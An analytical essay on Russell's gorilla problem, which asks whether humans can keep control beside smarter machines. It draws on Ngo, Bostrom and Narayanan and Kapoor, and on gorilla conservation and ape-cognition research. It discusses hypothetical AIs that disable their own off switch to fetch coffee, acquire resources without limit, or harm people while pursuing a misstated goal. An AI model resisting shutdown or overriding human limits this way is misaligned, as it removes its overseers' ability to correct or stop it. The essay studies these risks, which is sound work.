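# Russell's gorilla problem: can humans keep supremacy and autonomy beside more intelligent machines?

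## What Russell's gorilla problem says

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), named the problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He named it after gorillas, whose ancestors also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans some ten million years ago. Russell writes that gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow", and he does not want humans to end up in the same position relative to machines.

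The question is part of the wider problem of control, which is how people could keep power over machines more capable than they are. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the US Senate in December 2023, Russell (2023) asked how people can maintain power "forever" over entities that will eventually become more powerful. "Forever" makes this a hard demand, because a safeguard that fails after fifty years still leaves people in the gorillas' position.

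In Russell's view, the problem depends on how competent machines are, not on whether they become conscious. A chess player loses to a stronger program whether or not the program feels anything. Russell asks the reader to imagine analysing some code and finding that, once it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that the code will also produce consciousness would not change this prediction, because the prediction came from analysing the code.

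### Intelligence, supremacy and autonomy

To Russell, an agent (anything that perceives and acts) is intelligent to the degree that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. This definition covers people, machines and even bacteria. *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses more glucose and tumbles when it senses less, so its movements tend to bring it what it needs. By Russell's definition, that makes it very slightly intelligent. But it never learns, and would keep following trails of glucose even if every one ended in poison.

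The definition does not specify an objective, so an agent could count as intelligent whether it was superb at curing disease or at computing digits of pi. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he based on a chapter of the book, Russell uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses that are divisible by 17.

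In the same article, Russell answers Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell's counterexample is the chimpanzee, which probably has a better short-term memory than people do, even for rows of digits. On Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. The example refutes Kelly's conclusion but not his premise, which Russell largely shares. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls a single scale of intelligence "completely inapplicable" to machines, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. So "substantially greater intelligence" has to mean greater ability in whatever determines who controls whom. Recalling digits is evidently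 not one of the deciding abilities, and the comparison with gorillas does not identify them.

Russell pairs the other two terms, supremacy and autonomy, without defining either. Supremacy is best understood as the power to decide what happens to others, and autonomy as the ability to direct one's own life and institutions. A small country beside a large one can run its own schools and courts for centuries without supremacy over anybody, though it may lack the power to stop its neighbour from ending the arrangement. People can also lose autonomy without anyone taking it from them. Near the end of the book, Russell worries that people will hand the running of their civilisation to helpful machines, see no point in spending years learning what the machines already know, and collectively lose their autonomy even though each person made a sensible choice.

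Russell's preface describes the control problem as retaining "absolute power" over stronger machines, which is the strictest form of supremacy. A reader who cares mainly about autonomy might accept less, but would then want to know how secure human autonomy can be when machines hold supremacy.

### The argument in four claims

Russell later put the argument in three lines. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore humans face the problem of retaining power over entities far more powerful than themselves. With the gorillas back in, and with each step on its own line so that one can test it, the argument comes to four claims:

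1. Humans control the fate of gorillas because they are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become substantially more intelligent than humans.
3. Whatever gave humans control over gorillas would then give machines control over humans.
4. A party in that position keeps only what the stronger party allows.

Russell writes that human control over other species "is a result of our intelligence", but he does not argue for this claim or give a history of how that control came about. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, an online introduction to the subject, lists three things that keep gorillas, elephants and tigers from overwhelming people: technology such as spears and enclosures, strength of numbers, and raw cunning. All three may ultimately come from intelligence, but they are separate advantages, and a clever human alone in a forest has only cunning.

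Russell supports the claim that machines will overtake people with an argument from physics and a cautionary tale about nuclear energy. His argument is to ask what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The tale begins on September 11, 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London the next day, went for a walk and came up with the neutron-induced chain reaction.

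The story is good evidence that an eminent expert's denial can be proved wrong within a day, but not that any particular breakthrough is coming. Russell himself wrote in 2019 that success in AI would not necessarily happen and that he thought it quite unlikely within the next few years. Four years later he told the Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now saw general-purpose AI (machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability) as much closer than before.

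Russell's argument depends mostly on the claim that intelligence, which gave humans power over gorillas, would also give machines power over humans. Russell defines intelligence as the tendency of one's actions to achieve one's objectives, and in 2022 he defined power as the ability to achieve them "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". A more intelligent agent can still be less powerful if it lacks means, even though these definitions make the claim look almost like a truism. A brilliant prisoner, for example, is as intelligent as she was before she was locked up and still picks the best action open to her, but that action achieves very little.

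Greater intelligence therefore leads to greater power only if the intelligent party can obtain tools, money, allies or access, or if somebody hands them over. Russell thinks people are already handing them over. He pointed out in 2023 that AI systems could send email, post on social media, buy goods and services online and hire humans to carry out tasks, so a machine would need neither a body nor built-in weapons to do enormous damage. This is a reason to think AI systems already have the access they would need, though intelligence alone did not give it to them, since people chose to connect them.

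The claim that the weaker party keeps only what the stronger allows does not imply harm, because the stronger party may allow a great deal. If all four claims hold, the human future would depend on decisions that humans do not make. One would still need a reason to think those decisions would be bad.

Russell's gorilla problem is an argument by analogy, which can make a danger plausible but can't prove it. Suppose an engineer sees one bridge fall and worries about a second. She has to find out why the first one fell. She should close the road if the rivets failed and the second bridge has the same rivets. But if a flood brought down the first bridge and the second stands over a railway line, the collapse gives her no reason to worry about the second. Similarly, the fate of gorillas is evidence about the fate of humans only to the extent that whatever put gorillas under human control would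 also be present between humans and machines.

The ancestors of gorillas did not design humans, choose their goals or test them first, whereas people do or could do all of this with machines. Russell recognises this difference. He writes that AI, unlike a visit from aliens, is something "over which we have some say". At the end of the book he also denies that people living beside well-designed machines would be like children, pets or zoo animals, partly because children cannot switch their parents off. He finds "no analog in our present world" for the relationship between people and such machines. This remark is about beneficial machines, so it does not withdraw the comparison with gorillas. But it does limit the comparison to machines that people have designed badly, so Russell needs to explain why people would design them badly.

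### From the gorillas to King Midas

Russell acknowledges that the gorilla comparison supports little by itself. If unease about a superior intelligence were the only consideration, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban general-purpose, human-level AI. He recoils from a ban and doubts that it would work. He estimates the economic value of such AI at thousands of trillions of dollars. The important advances happen on whiteboards, where nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, and research on innocuous tools such as game-playing programs often yields general techniques. He therefore asks why better AI might be bad in the first place, and the rest of his argument does not depend on the gorilla comparison.

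Russell's answer starts with what he calls the standard model, in which people build a machine to optimise a fixed objective they supply, then let it run. Much of modern science and engineering takes the same approach. Control theorists minimise a cost function, economists maximise the utility of individuals, and statisticians minimise an expected loss. The approach is fairly harmless when the machine is weak, or when the task is a board game with an aim that is easy to state. Outside such settings, people can rarely state completely what they want.

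Russell names the resulting failure after King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and died in misery when his food, drink and family did too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made the same point about machines in 1960, after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than its programmer. Wiener warned that people who use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Russell gives the example of a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it induces tumours in every living person, because running medical trials on everyone at once is the quickest way to find a cure.

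The machine in this story can do harm without malice. If two things people value depend on the same limited resources and the objective mentions only one, the highest-scoring plan uses all the resources for that one and leaves none for the other. Russell gives a smaller example, a self-driving car. If a passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, the car drives at 180 miles per hour. If she adds that it must respect the speed limit, it brakes and accelerates as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. After enough corrections, it drives roughly as a skilled human would. Engineers can make these corrections because they have simulators, test tracks and professional drivers ready to take over. Russell thinks a superintelligent system with global reach would offer no simulator and no second attempt, so he expects errors in its objective to be fatal rather than just expensive.

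Russell also gives a present-day example, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They are designed to maximise clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell holds such algorithms partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism and the decay of democratic institutions. A plausible mechanism is weak evidence for so large a claim, since both trends have many other possible causes. The example still works well enough as an illustration of a simple program with an incomplete objective.

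A machine that misbehaves may also resist being switched off, because staying on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other objective. Russell's example is a machine that fetches coffee. Suppose, with invented figures, that it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, that it succeeds 95 times in 100 when nobody interferes, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If the machine leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. If it disables the switch first, and doing so does not reduce its score, its expected score is 0.95. A machine that simply chooses the action with the higher expected score therefore disables the switch. In general, when the chance of a switch-off is *p*, disabling the switch raises the expected score by 0.95 × *p*, and the machine will do so whenever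 that gain exceeds any score it loses by disabling the switch.

A machine told to fetch coffee has to stay on to do it, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of curing cancer or computing pi. Money, computing power, better algorithms and knowledge are also useful for most goals. Because more of these is nearly always better, Russell expects a capable machine to keep acquiring them without limit and eventually come into conflict with people who want them too.

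The argument assumes that the machine knows about the switch, has some way to disable it, and judges its actions only by the coffee. A designer could subtract points for tampering, but she would then face the Midas problem again, because she would have to write down everything that counts as tampering, including talking the owner out of pressing the switch. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to let people switch them off.

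Several well-known researchers reject this argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of takeover project the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence in general. Russell replies that a machine will try to preserve itself whether or not anyone builds in the instinct, because self-preservation is a subgoal of whatever objective the machine has. This seems right against LeCun's claim about instincts, as the coffee example shows. But the example does not show how strongly an actual machine would act on the subgoal, which depends on how closely the machine resembles the single-minded calculator in the example.

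The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a different objection. He thinks a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal that humans gave it, yet fail to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell replies that the machine may well understand that people dislike the outcome, but has no reason to change course if their dislike appears nowhere in its objective. Russell's logic is hard to fault. Brooks could answer that engineers are unlikely ever to build a system that understands so much about people but has learnt none of their concerns. Whether that is true depends on how training works in practice.

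Large language models, which have since become prominent, make the question more pressing because they do not fit the standard model neatly. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, without specifying an objective for them to pursue in the world. Russell told the Senate that this makes matters worse, because one would expect such models to pick up human-like objectives, yet nobody can tell what those objectives are or when they become active. If he is right, the Midas story needs amending for these systems, since there is no stated wish for the machine to take too literally. The argument about instrumental goals needs less change, because it applies to nearly any objective, known or unknown, provided the system really pursues one.

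### Forerunners from Butler to Bostrom

Russell traces the worry to 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, complained about mechanical calculators and wondered whether such machines might one day find a way to fix their own defects. His remark remained obscure, and the English novelist Samuel Butler was the first to develop the theme at length. In 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, concluded that people were creating their own successors, and predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Russell makes the same comparison with gorillas, but Butler's choice of animals suggests that machines might look after humans, since people feed and shelter their horses.

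In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler turned the letter into a debate. The novel's imaginary country has fought a civil war over machinery and banned all of it. The party that opposes machines argues that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", so people may never notice that they are losing. The other side's best reply is that machines are only extra limbs worn outside the body. If so, humans would have no rival to lose to. Russell reads Butler as ambivalent about the ban, and the novel's society without machines is strikingly harmonious.

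Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, took up the idea in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as Butler had described. He added that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In a radio talk the same year, he raised the possibility of turning off the power at strategic moments. He had little faith in this, and thought that even if it worked, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell uses the coffee machine to explain why turning off the power might not work.

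In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to think that machines would far surpass human intelligence once they had matched it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses every human at all such activities could design a still better machine, which could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Russell remarks that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. He also cautions that each improvement might be harder to achieve than the one before, in which case the process would peter out.

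The gorilla comparison comes from Bostrom, who observed in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. Comparisons to horses and dogs had suggested servitude under a master who has a use for them. People have little use for gorillas, so this comparison is bleaker. It is probably also more apt, since a superintelligent machine might have no use for people either. Bostrom immediately added that people have an advantage gorillas never had, because they get to build the superintelligence.

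### Ngo's second-species argument

If people get to build the machines, a defender of the comparison has to explain how they would come to build ones that displace them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out to do this in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a series of essays from 2020. He starts from the same picture as Russell. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology, and if machines become better at those things and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thinks this plausible and also thinks that it leans on vague concepts, so he breaks it into premises:

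1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they aim at outcomes that people would not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The premise about greater intelligence repeats what Russell assumes, but Ngo's support for it is relevant to the gorilla comparison. He attributes human success more to what people learn from one another than to the individual brain. He points out that machines can have a similar advantage, because people can copy a finished AI at will, and the copies can share what they learn and help improve their successors. Someone who doubts that any single machine will outthink the whole of human society therefore still has to consider the combined output of a great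 many copies.

The premise about large-scale goals states an assumption that the gorilla comparison leaves implicit, because humans obviously pursue goals of their own. Whether machines would do so is an open question. A system could in principle be far better than people at answering scientific questions and have no plans at all. Russell takes the goal from the standard model, which defines a machine as something that pursues an objective. Ngo does not assume this and has to argue that training will tend to produce goal-directed systems, and that people will want such systems because agents that act on their own are more useful.

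The comparison also leaves out misalignment. Evolution shaped humans and gorillas separately and gave neither any reason to look after the other, whereas developers train machines and select them for doing what developers like. Ngo worries that this selection works on behaviour. Training rewards a system for acting well in the situations that come up, but a variety of underlying goals could produce the same good conduct there and lead to different conduct elsewhere. This goes beyond the Midas problem, because even if somebody stated an objective perfectly, the machine might end up with a different goal.

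The premise about control corresponds to the doubtful step from intelligence to power in Russell's argument, and Ngo treats it as uncertain. He lists circumstances that would affect the outcome: how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people restrict what the systems may do, and how well companies and governments coordinate. The gorillas had no equivalent of any of these. An argument that accounts for them makes a weaker prediction than the gorilla comparison, but it is much more useful because it helps us see what would have to go wrong.

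Ngo's four premises also make it easier to see how much the short version assumes. Suppose a reader gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. This is far too high for comfort, but the comparison with gorillas had made the conclusion feel close to certain, mainly because it left the intermediate steps unstated.

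The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached much the same verdict in his January 2024 essay *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*. He reduces the second-species argument to a single premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth and more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. Carlsmith says the logic is very far from airtight, but he likes the argument as a way of prompting the right intuition, and he says something like it when he has only a sentence or two to explain the risk from AI. That seems a fair use of it. A person who has never considered the matter learns from the gorillas that a species can lose its say over its own future without anyone having planned it. Whether the same thing could happen to people depends on what it was about humans that made the gorillas lose control of their future.

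## Where human power over gorillas came from

Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and geneticists can estimate when the two lines separated. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gorillas split from the line that led to humans and chimpanzees 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago, and that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Other estimates differ by a million years or more. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 9 million years for the gorilla split and about 7 million for the chimpanzee split. NIH's *Gorilla Genome Yields Surprises* (2012), which describes the first draft of the gorilla genome, gives ranges of 8.5 to 12 million and 5.5 to 7 million.

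The Sanger Institute's *What have we got in common with a Gorilla?* (2012) points out that species can separate over a long period, so these dates may not mark a clean break. About 15 per cent of the human genome is closer to the gorilla's than to the chimpanzee's, even though chimpanzees are our nearest relatives overall. This can happen because the ancestral population carried several versions of many genes, and each descendant line kept its own mix of them.

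In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally "created" the human lineage. This is true only in the sense that those ancestors were also ours. No gorilla produced a human, and no animal in the shared population chose what its descendants would become. Gorillas also kept evolving after the two lineages split, although Edoardo Campanella, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in a 2024 Taipei Times article that they stayed at the biological level of the shared ancestors while humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. According to NIH, gorillas' genes for hearing and brain development changed quickly, as did a gene that affects the hard coating on the knuckle pads they walk on. Gorillas are well adapted to a forest where no relative of theirs had any power over them for most of the last ten million years.

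That timing matters for Russell's claim that humans control the fate of gorillas because they are more intelligent. Human control arrived very recently, and it works through quite specific means. If a difference in brains were enough, we would expect control to have arrived with the bigger brain.

### How people harm gorillas

Western lowland gorillas make up about 99 per cent of all gorillas. The International Union for Conservation of Nature estimates in *Western Lowland Gorilla* that there were about 361,900 of them in 2013 and that the number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year. If that rate has held, the 2013 estimate implies that about 254,000 are left in 2026.

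People kill gorillas mainly for meat. Hunters shoot some on purpose, and others die in snares set for antelopes. Logging roads let hunters and ammunition into the forest and meat out. A stretch of forest's distance from an unprotected road and whether it has guards predict its gorilla density very well. 59 per cent of western lowland gorillas live in places without guards.

Disease is the other great threat. Ebola has killed large numbers of western gorillas in some of the most remote parts of their range. Gorillas breed so slowly that a population would need 75 to 131 years to recover from an outbreak, even without hunting. Scientists do not fully understand how Ebola spreads among gorillas, so it is a poor example of human control. But people make it easier for diseases to pass between humans and gorillas when they open up remote forests for logging, mining and settlement.

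Grauer's gorillas live in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where war has worsened their decline. Fewer than 7,000 remain, about 60 per cent fewer than two decades ago, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). A 2016 estimate was only 3,800. Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC* explains that researchers later arrived at a larger figure, with many of the animals living outside national parks. The cause of the decline is clear. In *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*, Williamson (2019) describes how soldiers and militias brought firearms into the region and took part in illegal mining, and how hunters killed thousands of gorillas to feed the miners.

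The Cross River gorilla, which lives on the Nigeria-Cameroon border, is the rarest of the four gorilla subspecies. The African Conservation Foundation's *Cross River Gorilla Alliance Workshop* puts the population at 250 to 300, and WWF's *Cross River gorilla* at 200 to 300. People there have cleared much of the forest for timber, crops and livestock.

Some of this harm is deliberate, since a hunter who shoots a gorilla means to kill it. But hardly anyone wants gorillas to die out. The miners want food, the logging companies want timber and the farmers want fields. The species declines because people pursue these aims without giving gorillas much weight. Russell expects something similar from a machine whose objective leaves out something that humans value. In this respect, the gorilla comparison is better than a story about conquest by a hostile enemy.

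The same facts complicate the claim that a weaker party keeps only what the stronger party allows, because humans do not act as a single party. Every country with wild gorillas forbids killing or capturing them, but enforcement is often poor and the killing continues. Governments, companies, rangers and hunters act separately, so gorillas depend on the restraint of whoever is in their forest with a gun. If people ever lived beside many powerful machines with different goals, the goodwill of most of those machines might not be enough to protect people either.

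### Why mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas have done much better. They numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives a total of 1,063 from censuses in 2015 and 2018. It also quotes a Ugandan wildlife official, Joward Baluku, as saying that preliminary results from a new census show further growth. In 2018 IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

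People brought about this recovery. Rangers patrol the parks, vets treat sick animals, and the governments of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo cooperate across their borders. Communities near the parks receive part of the money that tourists pay to see gorillas, which gives them a reason to tolerate animals they might otherwise regard as a threat. It also helps that people do not hunt mountain gorillas for meat, as Williamson points out. So the recovery rests partly on affection and partly on income, and the gorillas' safety depends on tourism continuing to make them worth more to their neighbours alive than dead.

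Human protection of gorillas can lapse quickly. In 2007 at least ten mountain gorillas died in massacres in the Congo's Virunga National Park. Rebels then occupied part of the park for more than a year and the rangers had to leave, so nobody was protecting the gorillas there. The gorillas could do nothing to end a war they had not caused. Senckenberg warns that the recent gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting and managing the population. On IUCN's measure of how close a species is to full recovery across its original range, mountain gorillas score only 25 per cent and Grauer's gorillas 15 per cent.

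People can harm gorillas without meaning to, even when they are trying to protect them. Brno Daily's *Brno-Based Research Team Investigates New Threats To Gorilla Populations in Central Africa* (2026) describes a study of parasites in almost two-thirds of the mountain gorilla population. The researchers link severe and sometimes fatal stomach disease to a type of worm typical of pigs. Farmers had earlier taken over the lower slopes, which pushed the gorillas up to colder, wetter ground where the worm is more common. Conservation then increased the number of gorillas in this confined space. The researchers also suspect that livestock and manure near the park play a role, but they have not shown this.

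Mountain gorillas are good evidence that a much stronger party can choose to be kind. Their numbers are increasing, which counts against reading the gorilla comparison as a prediction of extinction. They also still direct much of their own lives, choosing their companions, their routes and most of their food. But they cannot secure any of this for themselves. Russell wants humans to keep their autonomy "forever", and by that standard a life like the gorillas' would be better than extinction but still a defeat.

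### What separates humans from other apes

An adult human brain is roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with about 500 for a gorilla and 400 for a chimpanzee. But brain size is an unreliable guide to ability. An African elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, and wild chimpanzees use tools far more often than wild gorillas do, despite having smaller brains. To find out what human minds do differently, researchers have to test them on particular tasks.

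In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved finding a hidden reward after it had moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and working out which tool would reach some food. The social tests involved learning a solution by watching somebody, following a gaze or a pointing finger, and recognising what a person was trying to do.

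On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent correct, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children averaged about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the gap was widest in learning by watching, where most children scored full marks and most apes scored zero.

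Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use those skills to acquire their other skills. If the main difference from other apes were greater general intelligence from birth, the two-year-olds should have been ahead on both kinds of test. Adults far outperform chimpanzees on physical problems too, but the hypothesis predicts this, because adults have spent years learning from others.

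Critics have questioned whether the comparison was fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes had to read the intentions of a member of another. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in 2019 that studies of this kind confuse species with upbringing, since the children grow up in families with adults who point and talk, while the apes often grow up orphaned or caged. These are serious objections to the size of the social gap, but they matter less for the physical tests, where the chimpanzees matched the children despite the same disadvantages.

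### Culture that builds on itself

The ability to learn from others matters so much because it lets knowledge and technique build up over generations until they exceed what any individual could invent. Researchers call this cumulative culture. No one person could work out how to make a rifle starting from ore in the ground, but a gunsmith can make one because thousands of people before him solved parts of the problem.

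Lewis Dean and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a puzzle box that had three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the one before. They left the box with groups of chimpanzees for 30 hours, and only one of 33 animals reached the last stage. Eight groups of three- and four-year-old children had it for two and a half hours, and in five of those groups at least two children reached the last stage. The children showed one another what to do, explained it in words, copied one another closely and gave away some of the stickers they had won. The apes did very little of this, and the children who received the most help got furthest. So generosity, which most people would not count as intelligence, was part of what set the children apart.

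Later research has narrowed the gap somewhat. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from each other what they fail to work out alone, which some researchers had thought only humans could do. The same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result for bumblebees with a box that took two steps to open.

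There is also some evidence that wild chimpanzees accumulate culture. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic links between chimpanzee populations with how they find food. The most complex sets of tools tend to occur in populations that past migration had connected. This suggests that migrating females carried techniques from group to group, where others could improve on them. The evidence is indirect, since nobody saw the techniques improve.

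In 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman reasonably concluded from such findings that accumulation is not unique to humans, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Animal traditions improve a little and then stop, whereas each human invention makes further inventions possible. If Morgan and Feldman are right, a fairly small difference in how well a species learns and combines ideas could, given enough time, produce an enormous difference in power.

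Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools across 3.3 million years of the archaeological record. They estimated that toolmakers could manage up to about six steps without inherited know-how. Tools mostly stayed near that level until about 600,000 years ago, after which some took as many as 18 steps. This evidence suggests that cumulative culture took off in the most recent 6 per cent of the time since the gorilla split, though perishable tools of wood or fibre might have suggested a different date if any had survived.

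An individual's intelligence is of limited use without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had seen the Yandruwandha make cakes from nardoo, a local fern, so they made their own. They ate plenty of it but grew weaker and died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they had probably skipped preparation steps that remove an enzyme which destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

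### Brains changed little while power grew

These findings support an objection to Russell's claim that intelligence gave humans control over gorillas. The oldest known fossils that many researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and their braincases were already as large as ours. Brain shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, but farming, writing, states, guns and logging roads all came later. Over the last 12,000 years, the human population grew from a few million to more than eight billion, and people gained the power to decide whether gorillas survive. The brain hardly changed in that period, so it cannot explain this growth, but technology and large-scale cooperation can.

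Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, turned this into an argument about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They deny that biology sets the limits of human ability. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but far more knowledge and much better tools. By the standards of people before technology, they would already count as superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think arguments about "superintelligence" compare the wrong things. They prefer to ask how capable AI systems are and, separately, how much power those systems have. People can limit a capable system's power by restricting what it has the permission and means to do.

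On their view, AI is also another tool that extends what people can do. This differs from the original case because gorillas cannot use human technology themselves, so they benefit from it only when people use it on their behalf, as vets do. A chemist or a tax inspector can use AI, and may become more capable as the systems improve.

The obvious reply is that intelligence makes culture possible. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers in the United States, learned to use several hundred symbols and to strike sharp flakes from stones. He had better access to human culture than any wild ape, but he never built on what he learned. Apes have much less of whatever lets humans take in a culture and extend it.

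I think that the objection and the reply are answers to different questions.

Humans built up a culture and gorillas did not because human intelligence includes a talent for learning from others. That accumulated culture explains why humans gained power over gorillas only in the last few thousand years, though they had been just as intelligent long before. Russell's claim is therefore true if it means that human intelligence was necessary for this power, but not if it means that intelligence was sufficient.

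AI systems can have a culture too, so this correction does not make machines safe. A language model starts with much of what people have written, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of her culture, but a new copy of a trained model has all its skills within minutes. The many copies that Ngo described could also accumulate knowledge much faster than people did, though experiments, factories and harvests would still take time.

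However, copies do not automatically share what they learn during a task. They need a channel, such as further training or shared notes, and people can try to control those channels. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that people may also be able to use whatever the machines discover.

That is reassuring to the extent that people with AI tools can keep up with AI systems working alone. Chess is a discouraging example. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today the person adds little or nothing. However, people hold the property, offices and legal rights on which power in a society depends, while chess players have no comparable control over their game. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where people keep these things rather than hand them over because machines use them better.

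### Which abilities confer power

Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence has no single scale. One of Russell's replies is that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension at once, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. Russell considers this a rather strong assumption and relies instead on the example of the chimpanzee, which supposedly has better short-term memory than humans.

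The claim about memory comes from experiments that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007. They had taught chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the hardest version of their test, five numerals flashed at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the chimpanzee had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. A young male called Ayumu got about 80 per cent right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, which is too little time to look around the screen. University students did about as well when they had 650 milliseconds, but got only about 40 per cent right at 210.

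However, Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, who then matched his accuracy. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two people they had trained did at least as well. The task also mainly tests memory for places seen at a glance, so it is weak evidence about recalling a row of digits, which is how Russell describes it. A single remarkable chimpanzee set the record, and his mother, Ai, did no better than the students.

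Russell's example is therefore probably wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds a large share of them months later. Few people could do this without notes, yet nutcrackers have no power over people. A species can have some better mental abilities than another and still have far less power, so Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. A machine could also far exceed people in many abilities without gaining power from them, if those abilities are like the nutcracker's.

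Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, complains that people who use the comparison skip this problem. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), he writes that the gorilla gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which capacities would put people in that position. He wants anyone who makes the argument to explain what a machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. He also points out that definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom has in mind roughly how well it finds ways to achieve a goal, so a system could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

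Brock is right about the short version of the argument, which goes from "better at many tasks" to "in charge" without explaining how one leads to the other. His own view, that one cannot understand intelligence properly without conscious involvement in the world, is less helpful because the danger Russell describes comes from a machine's competence, not from consciousness.

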